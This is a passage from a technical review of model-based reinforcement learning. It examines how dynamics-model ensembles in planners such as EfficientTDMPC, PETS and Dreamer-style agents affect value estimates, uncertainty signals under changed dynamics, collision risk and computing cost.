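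- A policy network proposes actions.

No part reconstructs the observation from the latent state, so the model can ignore details that don't affect reward, such as shading in an image. In the version that EfficientTDMPC builds on, the planner scores a sequence of $H$ actions by

$$\sum_{u=0}^{H-1}\gamma^u R(\hat z_{t+u},a_{t+u})+\gamma^H V(\hat z_{t+H})$$

where $\hat z$ marks a predicted latent state. The search resembles the cross-entropy method, but better elites get more weight, and some candidates come from the policy network.

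*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) made the method work on 104 simulated tasks with a single set of hyperparameters. It has five value networks but only one dynamics model. It plans only three steps ahead, so a plan's score depends heavily on the value networks, as in RefPlan. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) planned with TD-MPC2's dynamics but without its value networks, scoring each sequence by its distance from a goal state. On pendulum and cart-pole, results were close to random at horizons of up to ten steps. Swinging the pole up took a horizon of at least 20 to 50 steps.

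The value network can be badly wrong. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its policy network earned. The estimates were 15% off for a hopping robot with four action dimensions, 231% off for a trotting dog with 36, and 2,159% off for a running humanoid with 61. They attribute this overestimation to a mismatch between the planner, which chooses the actions that end up in the data, and the policy network, whose return the value network estimates. If the policy network favours an overrated action that the planner never takes, no new data correct the error.

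*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (BMPC; Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) narrows the gap by training the policy network to imitate the planner. The planner's old plans go out of date as it improves during training, so BMPC replans from a small share of the stored states and uses the results as new targets for the policy, a step called reanalyze. But the agent never executes these new plans, so any model errors behind them may go undetected.

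### Averaging over pairs of heads

Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient TDMPC*, started from BMPC and replaced its single dynamics model with four dynamics heads, small networks that share one encoder. All four simulate every candidate sequence. Two value heads then estimate what follows. For dynamics head $i$ and value head $j$, the estimated return is

$$\hat Q_H(z_t,\mathbf a;i,j)=\sum_{u=0}^{H-1}\gamma^uR(\hat z^{\,i}_{t+u},a_{t+u})+\gamma^HV_j(\hat z^{\,i}_{t+H}),\qquad \hat z^{\,i}_{t+u+1}=f_i(\hat z^{\,i}_{t+u},a_{t+u})$$

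and the planner uses the average over all pairs:

$$\hat Q_H(z_t,\mathbf a)=\frac{1}{N_fN_v}\sum_{i=1}^{N_f}\sum_{j=1}^{N_v}\hat Q_H(z_t,\mathbf a;i,j)$$

With $N_f=4$ and $N_v=2$, four rollouts give eight estimates. Averaging all eight is the same as averaging the two value heads for each rollout, then averaging across the four rollouts. BMPC already averaged its value heads, so the new part is the average over dynamics models.

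Each rollout uses one dynamics head throughout, as in the TS∞ variant of PETS, and the planner averages the returns rather than the latent states. This has the same form as the posterior averaging defined earlier, but each head predicts a single next state instead of a distribution, so the average does not account for randomness in the environment.

When it acts, EfficientTDMPC looks six steps ahead instead of three and also averages over depths:

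$$\frac16\sum_{h=1}^{6}\hat Q_h(z_t,\mathbf a)$$

The term for depth $h$ estimates the value of taking the first $h$ planned actions and then following the policy network. Suppose a six-step plan has an estimated value of 10 if the agent completes it but only 2 if the policy takes over earlier. Its average over the six depths is 3.3, so it loses to a plan worth 4 at every depth. Rejecting it is correct if the 10 comes from a model error at the sixth step, but a mistake if that estimate is accurate.

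### Learning to correct the model's errors

PETS trains its dynamics models separately from the reward. TD-MPC methods train the reward and value networks on latent states predicted by the dynamics model, with targets from the real trajectory. The networks therefore learn to predict the correct rewards and values even when the predicted latent state is wrong. EfficientTDMPC extends this to an ensemble by training the shared reward and value networks on every head's predictions. Evers and colleagues believe they are the first to do so.

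Suppose the latent state is a single number, and the encoder maps the real next state, whose target value is 10, to 5. Two dynamics heads predict 6 and 4. A value network trained only on encoded states might have learned to double the number, so it would output 12 and 8. EfficientTDMPC trains the value network to output 10 for both predictions. This correction is limited because the network's only input is the latent state. If another real state is encoded as 6 but is worth 12, the network cannot output the correct value for both states.

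The same training makes the heads poor substitutes for independent posterior samples. PETS gives each network its own bootstrap sample, but here all heads train on the same trajectories and differ only in their starting weights. Gradients from the reward and value losses also update the dynamics heads and the shared encoder. Every head learns to match the same encoded next state, and its predictions must yield the same rewards and values.

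The value target is also common to all heads:

$$y(z)=R(z,a)+\gamma\,\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{i=1}^{N_f}\bar V\big(f_i(z,a)\big)$$

Here $a$ is an action from the policy network and $\bar V$ is the average of slowly updated copies of the value heads. If one head's prediction leads to an inflated value, the error enters the target for all of them.

Independent posterior samples would differ wherever the data allow different dynamics, but jointly trained heads may agree there because their training pushed them toward the same predictions. Berger and colleagues note that researchers usually take agreement between latent models as a sign that the models match the environment. That inference is even less reliable when the models share so much.

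### Results on 42 tasks

Evers and colleagues tested EfficientTDMPC on 14 tasks from HumanoidBench, such as making a simulated humanoid robot with hands walk, sit or avoid poles. They also used 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, 21 easy and seven hard. The agent trained for 200,000 steps on each easy task and a million on each of the others, generally with four random seeds per task.

Across both benchmarks, EfficientTDMPC reached BMPC's final score with 57% fewer environment steps. Training time was similar because Evers and colleagues reduced the computation reanalyze requires.

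The combined score divides the return on each task by BMPC's final return on that task. If BMPC ended at 10 points and EfficientTDMPC at 50, the task would count as 5, even if 50 points were a poor result. Tasks on which BMPC learned little can therefore have a large effect on the average, so the 57% does not describe a typical task.

### How much came from the ensemble

To separate the contributions, Evers and colleagues used five tasks with at least five seeds each. They measured the area under the learning curve, which rewards both fast learning and a high final score. Adding only the dynamics ensemble to BMPC increased this area as follows:

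| Dynamics heads | Increase over BMPC |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 22% |
| 8 | 33% |

The gains had not levelled off at eight heads, but Evers and colleagues kept four to limit training time. In a second test, they added their changes to BMPC one after another. The longer horizon, less compute-intensive reanalyze and faster storage of new data helped slightly. Averaging over depths and then over four dynamics heads helped further, bringing the total increase to 56%. The ensemble therefore accounted for an important part of the improvement, but probably less than half.

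In an earlier test, reported in the master's thesis *EfficientTDMPC*, Evers (2026) added ensembles of two, four and eight heads to BMPC on four of the same five tasks, with six seeds each. The trends were generally positive, but no ensemble clearly outperformed BMPC. The later test's clearer result may be because it added a walking humanoid with hands or because it summarised whole learning curves.

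Neither test isolates the effect of averaging at planning time. The ensemble also changes the value targets, and the encoder, reward network and value network are trained on several predictions for each real state. Those networks might improve even if the planner used a single head.

In a further experiment on four tasks, Evers and colleagues loaded partly trained agents and planned from 512 stored states, once with a single pair of heads and once with the full average. They then executed the planned actions in the simulator. The single pair predicted a large advantage over the policy network's action, but its plans did much worse in the simulator than predicted, and often worse than the policy's action. The average predicted a smaller advantage, which agreed better with the simulator results.

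This is direct evidence that averaging reduces model exploitation, but the simulator ran only the three planned actions. The learned value heads estimated the rest of the return, so the check could not detect errors in long-term value. The comparison also changed the number of value heads from one to two, so part of the benefit may not come from the dynamics ensemble.

### A penalty on what the policy learns

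EfficientTDMPC can also subtract a penalty for disagreement, but only during reanalyze. The score becomes

$$\hat Q_H-\beta\hat\sigma,\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{i,j}\big[\hat Q_H(z_t,\mathbf a;i,j)\big]}{N_fN_v}$$

Suppose the four dynamics heads lead to returns of 10, 12, 14 and 16, and the two value heads agree exactly. The mean is 13 and the variance is 5, so $\hat\sigma=\sqrt{5/8}=0.79$. With the standard setting $\beta=10$, the penalty is 7.9 and the score falls to 5.1.

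The formula treats the eight estimates as independent, although only four in this example are different. Evers and colleagues acknowledge that the formula underestimates the uncertainty, but report no problems in practice. Dividing by the number of pairs also makes the penalty depend on the ensemble's size. Setting $\beta=10$ subtracts 3.5 standard deviations of the return with eight estimates, but would subtract only 2.5 with eight dynamics heads and the same spread. A designer who enlarges the ensemble may therefore have to retune $\beta$.

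The penalty applies during replanning, where errors are hardest to correct because the agent never executes the replanned actions. When the agent acts, it ignores the penalty, so it can still try uncertain plans and learn from the outcome. On four HumanoidBench tasks, also applying the penalty during acting brought no further improvement.

Evers and colleagues compared $\beta=10$ with no penalty on eight tasks, with eight seeds each. The penalty helped on the humanoid tasks that can end early, for instance when the robot falls. It did not help on the four Control Suite tasks or on crawling, a humanoid task that cannot end early. On the humanoid walking task, $\beta=10$ was the best of five settings. Learning was worse with $\beta=30$ than with $\beta=10$, but still better than with no penalty.

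Based on this pattern, EfficientTDMPC uses the penalty only on tasks that can end early. The evidence for the rule is thin, because all the tasks that benefited involve the same robot. Crawling is the only one of the eight tasks that separates the effect of early endings from that of the robot. Evers and colleagues have not shown that the rule works on other benchmarks, and they derived it from tasks that also count towards their main result.

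### Dynamics errors or value errors

The penalty responds to disagreement between value heads as well as dynamics heads, so its success does not show which kind of error matters more. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that overestimated values are the main obstacle. When they added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, which normally acts without planning, performance fell on almost every task, even though MR.Q's dynamics model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's.

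Their remedy, MRS.Q, keeps a single dynamics model but uses the lowest of ten value estimates in training and planning. With two value functions instead of ten, its normalised score fell by 0.40 on humanoid tasks with hands, but by only 0.04 on the Control Suite. Chang and colleagues suggest that the Control Suite needs less caution because its rewards are smoother and its episodes don't end early. This matches the pattern Evers and colleagues found and suggests that uncertainty about long-term value may explain much of the penalty's benefit. A later member of the family, PL-MPC from *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), also changes how the planner, policy and value network interact and leaves the world model unchanged.

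A dynamics ensemble can still help, since the 22% gain with four heads came without a penalty. The evidence lacks a comparison that varies the numbers of dynamics heads and value heads separately.

### No test with changed dynamics

Each EfficientTDMPC experiment trained and tested the agent in the same simulated environment. The results measure how fast the agent learns, but not how well its plans work when the dynamics change. To test this, an experiment could shift a box's centre of mass with a hidden weight or put a cloth under half of its track, as *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (2026) did with a box-pushing robot.

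If the dynamics change, the heads may agree on a wrong prediction, as in any ensemble trained only on the old dynamics. EfficientTDMPC has a further weakness because its reward and value networks learned to correct the heads' errors under the old dynamics, and their training doesn't prepare them for different ones. Continued training would eventually fix both problems, but the experiments don't show how long that would take or whether four heads would adapt faster than one.

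## Three tests in which ensembles misjudged danger or change

Shared errors are a problem for every ensemble, not only for the jointly trained heads of EfficientTDMPC. Three studies from 2026 found that ensembles failed in ways that matter for planning. Two of them, on a block-pushing task and on Dreamer-style models, tested disagreement between ensemble members only as a warning signal. In the third, on robot navigation, a planner used an ensemble to choose its actions.

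### Why shared errors matter

The formula given earlier for the error of an ensemble's average comes from adding up covariances. Let the errors of $K$ models have mean zero, variance $\sigma^2$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error $\bar e$ is the sum of all $K^2$ covariances between the errors, divided by $K^2$. Of these covariances, $K$ are the models' own variances, $\sigma^2$, and the other $K(K-1)$ are $\rho\sigma^2$. Therefore

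$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{K\sigma^2+K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2}{K^2}=\sigma^2\Big[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big]$$

At a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models leaves a variance of $0.6\sigma^2$, and averaging a hundred leaves $0.505\sigma^2$. Adding a model to an ensemble of $K$ lowers the variance by $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/(K(K+1))$, as *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026) shows for ensembles that forecast investment returns. At the same correlation, a sixth model removes less than $0.02\sigma^2$. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a paper on automated judges, expresses the same result as an effective number of independent members, $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$. By this formula, five members with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

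Shared errors also make disagreement misleading. The expected variance of the members' predictions around their own average is

$$\sigma^2(1-\rho)\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)$$

As the correlation rises, the error of the average grows and the disagreement shrinks. With five members and a correlation of 0.5, the error of the average has variance $0.6\sigma^2$ and the disagreement is $0.4\sigma^2$. At a correlation of 0.9, they are $0.92\sigma^2$ and $0.08\sigma^2$. A change in the environment can be even worse, because it may add the same error $b$ to every member's prediction. The expected squared error of the average then rises by $b^2$, but the disagreement does not change.

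*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much ensemble disagreement understates prediction error in RWM-U, a learned simulator of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The ensemble's five members share 89% of their parameters. Their disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps (1 would be a perfect ranking), but it was far too small. Even one step ahead, the squared error was 174 times as large as the disagreement implied. In new ensembles that Singh trained on part of the data, the ratio was 7.6 for members that shared most of their network and 2.6 for independently trained members, though both figures come from only four trajectories.

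In the formulas above, a ratio of 174 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99 between the members' errors, and a ratio of 2.6 to about 0.7. Some of this correlation may come from noise in the robot's motion, which counts as a shared error because no member can predict it. Even so, training the members separately left their errors far from independent.

Theory also gives reason to doubt that disagreement among ensemble members measures a lack of data. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) analysed simplified networks with more parameters than training examples. They proved that the variance within such an ensemble measures how much the predictions would change if the models were larger. This variance generally has no standard interpretation as uncertainty.

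### A slippery floor in Push-T

Push-T is a simulated task in which a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) used it to test ensemble disagreement in DINO-WM, a world model that plans from images. DINO-WM uses a fixed, pretrained vision network to turn each image into a latent state. A second network, the predictor, predicts the next latent state from the last three latent states and the actions. It gives a single prediction with no measure of uncertainty, so Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors and used their disagreement as the measure.

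Khan and Šiljak trained a small network, called a probe, to read the block's position from a latent state, because the distance between two latent states does not show how far the block is from where the model predicted it would be. The physical error is the distance between the position the probe reads from the predicted state and the block's true position. They measured it in pixels of an image 512 pixels wide, in which the block is 120 pixels across.

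The main test used 200 pairs of rollouts. Both rollouts in a pair had the same starting state and actions, but something changed partway through one of them. The predictors received the three most recent real images and predicted one step ahead. Predicting the whole rollout from its first image would have given them no evidence of the change. The table compares each changed rollout with its unchanged counterpart.

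| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden 80-pixel shove to the block | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |
| Different lighting | unchanged | × 1.13 |

The figures for the shove are from the step at which it happened, when no predictor could have had any information about it. Two steps later, the images showed the displaced block, and disagreement had fallen to 0.74 of its normal level. Khan and Šiljak also used disagreement as an alarm, with a threshold that flagged 5% of unchanged rollouts. The alarm went off less often when the world had changed, flagging 2% of the rollouts on the slippery floor and 3% of those after the shove.

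The new lighting did not change the physics but caused the largest rise in disagreement. Khan and Šiljak conclude that disagreement rises when inputs are unfamiliar, but not when familiar inputs have unfamiliar consequences. The same push moves the block further on a slippery floor, but the floor looks like any other, so each image and action still resembles the training data.

Disagreement fell on the slippery floor, even though the block moved almost twice as far per step there. This is surprising because disagreement normally rises with how far the block moves. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar movement, disagreement was lower on the slippery floor in all five groups, by 14% to 45%.

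### What the predictors take from past images

A predictor could detect the slippery floor from how the block keeps sliding after a push. It can detect this sliding only by comparing images, because its numerical inputs include the pusher's velocity but not the block's. To test whether the predictors make this comparison, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images and left the current image and the actions unchanged. In one version, they replaced both with copies of the current image, which removed all visible motion. In another, they used images from a different rollout.

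On the slippery floor, the block typically moved 46 pixels across the three images once it was sliding. Removing this movement lowered the error of the released DINO-WM predictor by 2.5% and raised the errors of the three new predictors by only 2% to 3%. A predictor that used the movement should have done much worse. Substituting images from another rollout raised the error by 6% to 65%, depending on the model and the floor. The predictors therefore use the content of the past images but almost entirely ignore how the block moved between them.

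Disagreement showed the same pattern, rising by about 5% when the motion disappeared and by 24% to 28% when the images came from another rollout.

The vision network had retained the information. The probe could locate the block to within about 3 pixels, and a small classifier given the same three latent states could often tell the two floors apart, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Khan and Šiljak blame the training data. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, and the friction never varies. The current image and the action are therefore nearly enough to predict the next image, so learning to measure sliding would barely improve the predictor's accuracy.

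Khan and Šiljak infer that a more diverse ensemble would not help, because the block's response cannot make the members' predictions differ if they all ignore it. This is convincing for predictors with the same design and data, but less certain for an ensemble that mixes designs, since some members might learn to use the block's motion. They list a test of more diverse ensembles as future work.

### How far the Push-T result reaches

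The ensemble was small and poorly trained. Its three members had about 5% of the released predictor's training steps, and their prediction errors were more than twice as large. Khan and Šiljak reply that they compare each rollout with its own twin, so a uniform error in the level of disagreement cancels out. They also found that the fully trained predictor ignores the block's motion. But disagreement can only be measured between predictors, so they measured its fall only on the three undertrained ones.

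Another weakness is the probe's typical error of 4.8 pixels, which is large compared with the typical physical error of 7.9 on the normal floor. Correcting for the probe's errors strengthened the result, with the physical error rising by a factor of 3.04 on the slippery floor. The study covers one task, one world model and a simulator without randomness. No planner acted on the disagreement, so the study does not show how many more tasks a robot would have failed.

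In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that entered a zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. They tested a safety filter from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025). The filter overrides the driver when an ensemble's predictions disagree strongly. The gap between predicted and observed latent states jumped as the car entered the zone, but disagreement stayed below the filter's threshold until the car crashed.

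Disagreement was more useful when the dynamics stayed the same. In Push-T, its rank correlation with physical error fell from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 by step 15 of an imagined rollout. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five predictors, built on a similar fixed vision network, in a simulated running task. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the error in the predicted features when the actions came from a trained policy, but only 0.03 when they were random. In TD-MPC2, the correlation reached 0.78. Disagreement can therefore help sort familiar situations by difficulty, even if it misses a change in the dynamics.

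### Long rollouts in Dreamer-style models

Berger and colleagues kept the environment unchanged and tested whether disagreement reveals the errors that build up when a model predicts many steps ahead. Agents in the Dreamer family learn their policies from such imagined rollouts, which a recurrent latent model generates.

Berger and colleagues trained agents on four simulated tasks (cart-pole, cheetah, hopper and walker), with five random seeds each and a million steps per run. They tested the latent model with continuous random variables and with discrete ones. Five additional networks learned to predict the next latent state. These networks did not generate the rollouts, so their disagreement served only as a measurement.

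From each trained agent, the researchers took the ten states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. They started ten imagined 50-step rollouts from each state, then ran the same actions in the simulator. They used a decoder to translate the latent states into body positions and compared these with the true positions.

Disagreement in rollouts from unfamiliar states soon fell to normal levels while the errors grew, as described earlier. Errors also grew in rollouts from familiar states, where disagreement stayed low throughout. Rollouts that received a new image at every step stayed accurate or became more accurate, which suggests that the problem came from predicting many steps without correction.

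For example, suppose the model predicts a rollout in which the real robot would stumble. The latent model might drift towards a state that represents normal running, which is common in its training data. The five networks have all learned to predict what follows normal running, so they agree on the next step. That prediction may be correct for normal running, but the rollout no longer describes the robot that stumbled. Disagreement measures uncertainty only about the latest step, so it can be low even when an earlier error has made the rollout wrong.

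Berger and colleagues also compared predicted rewards with the rewards that the same actions earned in the simulator, starting from 1,000 random states per training run. The imagined rollouts systematically overestimated the reward, while rollouts corrected by images predicted it accurately. A trained agent spends much of its time doing well, so the states most familiar to its model also tend to have high rewards. Berger and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on imagined rollouts could learn to expect higher returns than the environment gives, but they did not measure how much this harms the policies.

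The evidence for the drift is mostly visual and comes from two-dimensional projections of rollouts from the best run on each task. Berger and colleagues call the result an observation, not a definitive finding. The choice of starting states may also exaggerate the fall in disagreement, because states picked for extreme disagreement will tend to be followed by less extreme ones even without drift. This objection does not apply to the familiar starting states, where disagreement stayed flat as the errors grew.

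The drift may not occur in other kinds of latent model. In Push-T, disagreement kept rising over 50 imagined steps but became worse at ranking the errors. Vakalis found that predicted states moved towards the training data, but did not find the full pattern specified in advance.

### Planning among moving obstacles

Wang (2026) tested planning itself in *Learning from World Feedback*. A simulated robot had to cross a 10-metre square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It measured distances with 32 laser beams but could not directly observe how the obstacles were moving. A collision ended the episode.

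Wang trained four kinds of dynamics model on the same 200 episodes and gave each to the same planner. At every step, the planner compared 50 sequences of ten actions and carried out the first action of the best one. Wang tested each model in 200 episodes.

| Dynamics model | Prediction error after ten steps | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent latent model | 0.72 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.90 | 38% |
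| Physics formula with learned correction | 1.18 | 18% |
| Fully learned model | 1.47 | 14% |

The ensemble consisted of three models, each a physics formula with a learned correction. Combining them reduced the prediction error by about a quarter but raised the collision rate from 18% to 38%. The collision rate was similar in all four training runs, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

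But this planner scored the average of the three predicted states rather than using posterior averaging. In the earlier example of the car on ice, the same shortcut made a plan that was certain to crash look safe.

The planner's cost function was also incomplete. Without an added risk term, it included only the distance to the goal after ten steps and a small penalty for effort, with no penalty for collisions. Averaging the scores correctly would not have fixed this omission. The result shows that an ensemble with better predictions can produce worse plans, but it provides little evidence about averaging returns when the cost function includes the danger.

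The missing penalty may also explain why more accurate models barely reduced collisions. When Wang increased the training data for the fully learned model from 25 episodes to 400, its prediction error fell by a factor of 3.4, but its collision rate fell only from 16% to 14%. Wang's own explanation is that hidden factors, such as the movement of an unseen obstacle, may shift the predicted cost of every candidate plan by a similar amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. However, an error shared by all the models is harmful if it favours one plan over another.

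### Penalising disagreement

In a second experiment, Wang added a risk term to the cost function and varied its weight. One version penalised disagreement about the predicted states. The other three used information about collisions: the distance to the nearest obstacle, the predicted time until the robot came too close to one, and the output of a small network trained on past collisions. The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

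| Weight of the risk term | Disagreement | Trained collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to nearest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Penalising disagreement between the models raised collisions from 26% to 34%. Wang attributes this to the models disagreeing mostly in open space, where there were few landmarks, and agreeing near obstacles the robot had already seen. The penalty therefore pushed the robot out of the open and into narrow gaps. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. Near moving obstacles, it was −0.06.

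The increase is less certain than the benefit of the other three risk terms. If the two sets of 200 episodes were independent, a difference of 8 percentage points would be about 1.75 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance. Wang used the same starting conditions for both sets, which may make the comparison more precise, but reports no test of the difference. The 26% baseline matches none of the collision rates in the first experiment, so it is unclear which model the planner used.

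The comparison was also uneven, because three of the risk terms gave the planner information about collisions and disagreement did not. A fairer test would include a collision penalty in every version and then measure whether adding a disagreement penalty helps. EfficientTDMPC comes closer to this, because it penalises disagreement about the return, which depends on whether the robot falls. Its penalty helped on humanoid tasks.

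Wang limits the claim to tasks with hidden state and abrupt costs, such as a collision that ends the episode. Wang expects accurate models to give better plans, and disagreement penalties to work better, when the robot can observe everything relevant and the dynamics are smooth. The penalty experiment used only one simulated environment.

### Proposed remedies

One way to notice changed dynamics is to compare each prediction with what actually happens. In Push-T, the gap between the predicted and observed latent states doubled on the slippery floor, where disagreement fell. Cao and Bansal built a safety filter on this gap. Their filter uses a learned safety value, which is low when the world model predicts that failure is hard to avoid. At each step the filter does the following:

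1. Measure the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one inferred from the new observation.
2. Set a radius that would have covered most of the recent distances.
3. Find the lowest safety value within that radius of the next predicted state.
4. If this value is below a threshold, replace the planned action with the safest one available.

The filter adjusts the radius as it goes. Let $\alpha$ be the share of errors allowed to fall outside the radius. After each step, the filter updates its working value $\alpha_t$ by

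$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error fell outside the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal used $\alpha=0.2$ and $\eta=0.05$. An error outside the radius then lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.20 to 0.16, so the next radius has to cover about 84% of past errors instead of 80%. An error inside it raises $\alpha_t$ by only 0.01. A fixed upper limit keeps the radius from growing until the filter considers meaningless latent states.

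Cao and Bansal tested the filter on recorded movements of a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as this one. The filter based on disagreement did well when the arm jerked suddenly, because the action itself was unfamiliar. In a simulated task with a timing mismatch, it had the fewest failures, but it often stopped the arm from finishing the job.

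This kind of filter can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, which may be too late if the first error is fatal. It also cannot check the later steps of an imagined plan, because there is nothing yet to compare them with. Its guarantee limits how often prediction errors exceed the radius, not how often the robot fails. The guarantee also assumes that new trajectories resemble those used for calibration.

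Khan and Šiljak propose changing what the predictor learns. The predictor could receive the motion of objects directly, or infer the current friction from a short history, much as RefPlan updates a belief about the dynamics while acting. Training with varied friction would probably solve the problem in Push-T, but the next change might affect something else that never varied in training. They suggest trusting ensemble disagreement only after checking whether the model's inputs make it possible to identify the change.

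For Dreamer-style models, Berger and colleagues doubt that better uncertainty estimates alone would be enough. They suggest restructuring the latent space or changing how the model learns it. Adding a penalty for distance from the training data did not work reliably. When Vakalis combined a distance score with disagreement, the combination ranked errors better in the models used to design it, but slightly worse in two other families of models.

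Singh's results suggest two ways to correct the size of the disagreement. RWM-U feeds the average prediction back to all its members at every step, which keeps them close together. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation after 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%, well below the 68% expected of a well-calibrated Gaussian. Multiplying the disagreement by a separate factor for each horizon brought this share close to 68%, but large errors remained more common than predicted. Factors fitted to the old dynamics would not correct disagreement that falls when the dynamics change.

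Wang proposes giving the planner a direct measure of the danger and checking any risk signal against real outcomes before using it. Disagreement would have failed this check, since it was only slightly better than chance at identifying collisions. A network trained on past collisions did far better, but collecting collision data, though easy in a simulator, is expensive on a real robot.

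## Computing cost, ensemble size and single-model alternatives

A planner that simulates every plan under several dynamics models needs more computation than one that uses a single model. The single-model planner could use that extra computation to compare more plans or to look further ahead. A fair test of averaging over models would therefore give both planners the same amount of computation, but most of the experiments described so far did not.

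### Predictions per decision

For a planner that samples action sequences, the number of one-step predictions behind each decision is

$$N\times I\times H\times P$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates per search iteration, $I$ the number of iterations and $H$ the horizon. $P$ is the number of particles or models that simulate each candidate. With 400 candidates, five iterations, a horizon of 30 steps and 20 particles, a planner like PETS makes 1.2 million predictions before every action. With one particle it makes 60,000.

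The same formula applies to EfficientTDMPC and to BMPC, the agent it builds on. Both plan when they act and also replan from stored states.

| Planner | Candidates | Iterations | Horizon | Dynamics heads | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientTDMPC, acting | 512 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 73,728 |
| BMPC, acting | 512 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 9,216 |
| EfficientTDMPC, replanning | 64 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4,608 |
| BMPC, replanning | 512 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 9,216 |

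EfficientTDMPC makes eight times as many predictions when acting, a factor of four from its four dynamics heads and a factor of two from its longer horizon. Yet training took 47 minutes per 100,000 decisions on one A100 graphics card, against 45 for BMPC, a difference within the measurement error. Evers and colleagues say replanning takes up most of the training time, so they cut its number of candidates eightfold. This slightly improved learning on HumanoidBench but slightly slowed it on the Control Suite.

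The prediction counts alone may not explain the similar times. Because four heads simulate each candidate, the eightfold cut only halves the predictions per replanned state, saving 4,608. Acting adds 64,512 predictions per decision, so the totals balance only if the agent replans 14 stored states per action. The published settings list a batch of 20 every ten steps. If that means 20 single states, the agent replans far fewer than 14 per action, and EfficientTDMPC makes more predictions overall in almost the same time.

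### Predictions and elapsed time

A graphics card can simulate many candidates under many models at once, but the steps of a rollout must run in order, and so must the search iterations. The elapsed time therefore depends heavily on the number of sequential steps, $I\times H$, which is 36 for EfficientTDMPC and 18 for BMPC. More dynamics heads do not increase this number, so they add little time until the card is fully occupied.

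Published timings are roughly consistent with this. *Dream-MPC* measured 18.8 milliseconds per decision for BMPC on an RTX 4090. *Q-Guided Stein Variational Model Predictive Control via RL-informed Policy Prior* (2025) measured 14.7 milliseconds for TD-MPC on a laptop with an RTX 4060. At its standard settings, BMPC makes six times as many predictions as TD-MPC did in that test, but its chain is only slightly longer (18 steps compared with 15). The graphics cards and code differed, so the similarity in timings may be partly a coincidence.

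In the laptop test PETS took 578 milliseconds per decision, or fewer than two decisions per second. Its chain had 75 steps, five times as many as TD-MPC's, but each decision took 39 times as long. PETS also compared 350 candidates per iteration instead of 100, so the test does not show how much of the delay came from the ensemble.

*Do My Samples Help?* (Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when planning with a physics simulator instead of a learned model. Planning time grew in proportion to the number of simulated steps, but more slowly than the number of parallel rollouts. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* reports that simulation time in the offline method NEUBAY only doubled when the numbers of models and rollouts both rose from five to 100. A robot's small onboard computer would run out of parallel capacity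 sooner.

Five independent networks take about five times the training computation and memory of one, however the planner uses them. The computation needed for each decision is separate, and an agent may need the ensemble only during training. The agent in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) learns from simulated trajectories drawn from a pool of 100 models, but once deployed it runs only its policy network.

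World models that predict from images may be large, so *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* uses one latent model and trains a separate ensemble of small networks to estimate uncertainty. This takes much less computation than copying the whole model, but all rollouts come from the same model, so a planner cannot average returns over several models.

### One randomly drawn model per rollout

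A planner can use an ensemble without making more predictions than a single-model planner. It draws one member at random for each candidate plan and keeps that member for the whole rollout. The candidate's expected score equals its average score over the ensemble, but a score from a single draw is noisier than that average.

In the earlier example with plans A, B and C, scoring each plan under all five models takes 15 rollouts and leads to plan C, which has an expected return of 7.2. Suppose the planner instead draws one model separately for each plan, which takes three rollouts. It picks B whenever B happens to draw model 1, which has a probability of 20%. Otherwise it picks C if C draws one of its four good models, and A if not. The probabilities of C and A are 64% and 16%, so the expected return is

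$$0.20(3.6)+0.64(7.2)+0.16(6)\approx6.3$$

The planner saves four-fifths of the computation and loses 0.9 in expected return.

The standard deviation of plan C's score falls from 3.6 with one draw to 0.8 with 20 independent draws. If the models are deterministic, sending exactly one particle through each of the five members removes this noise and takes a quarter as many predictions as 20 particles. Further particles are useful only for averaging over randomness in the environment.

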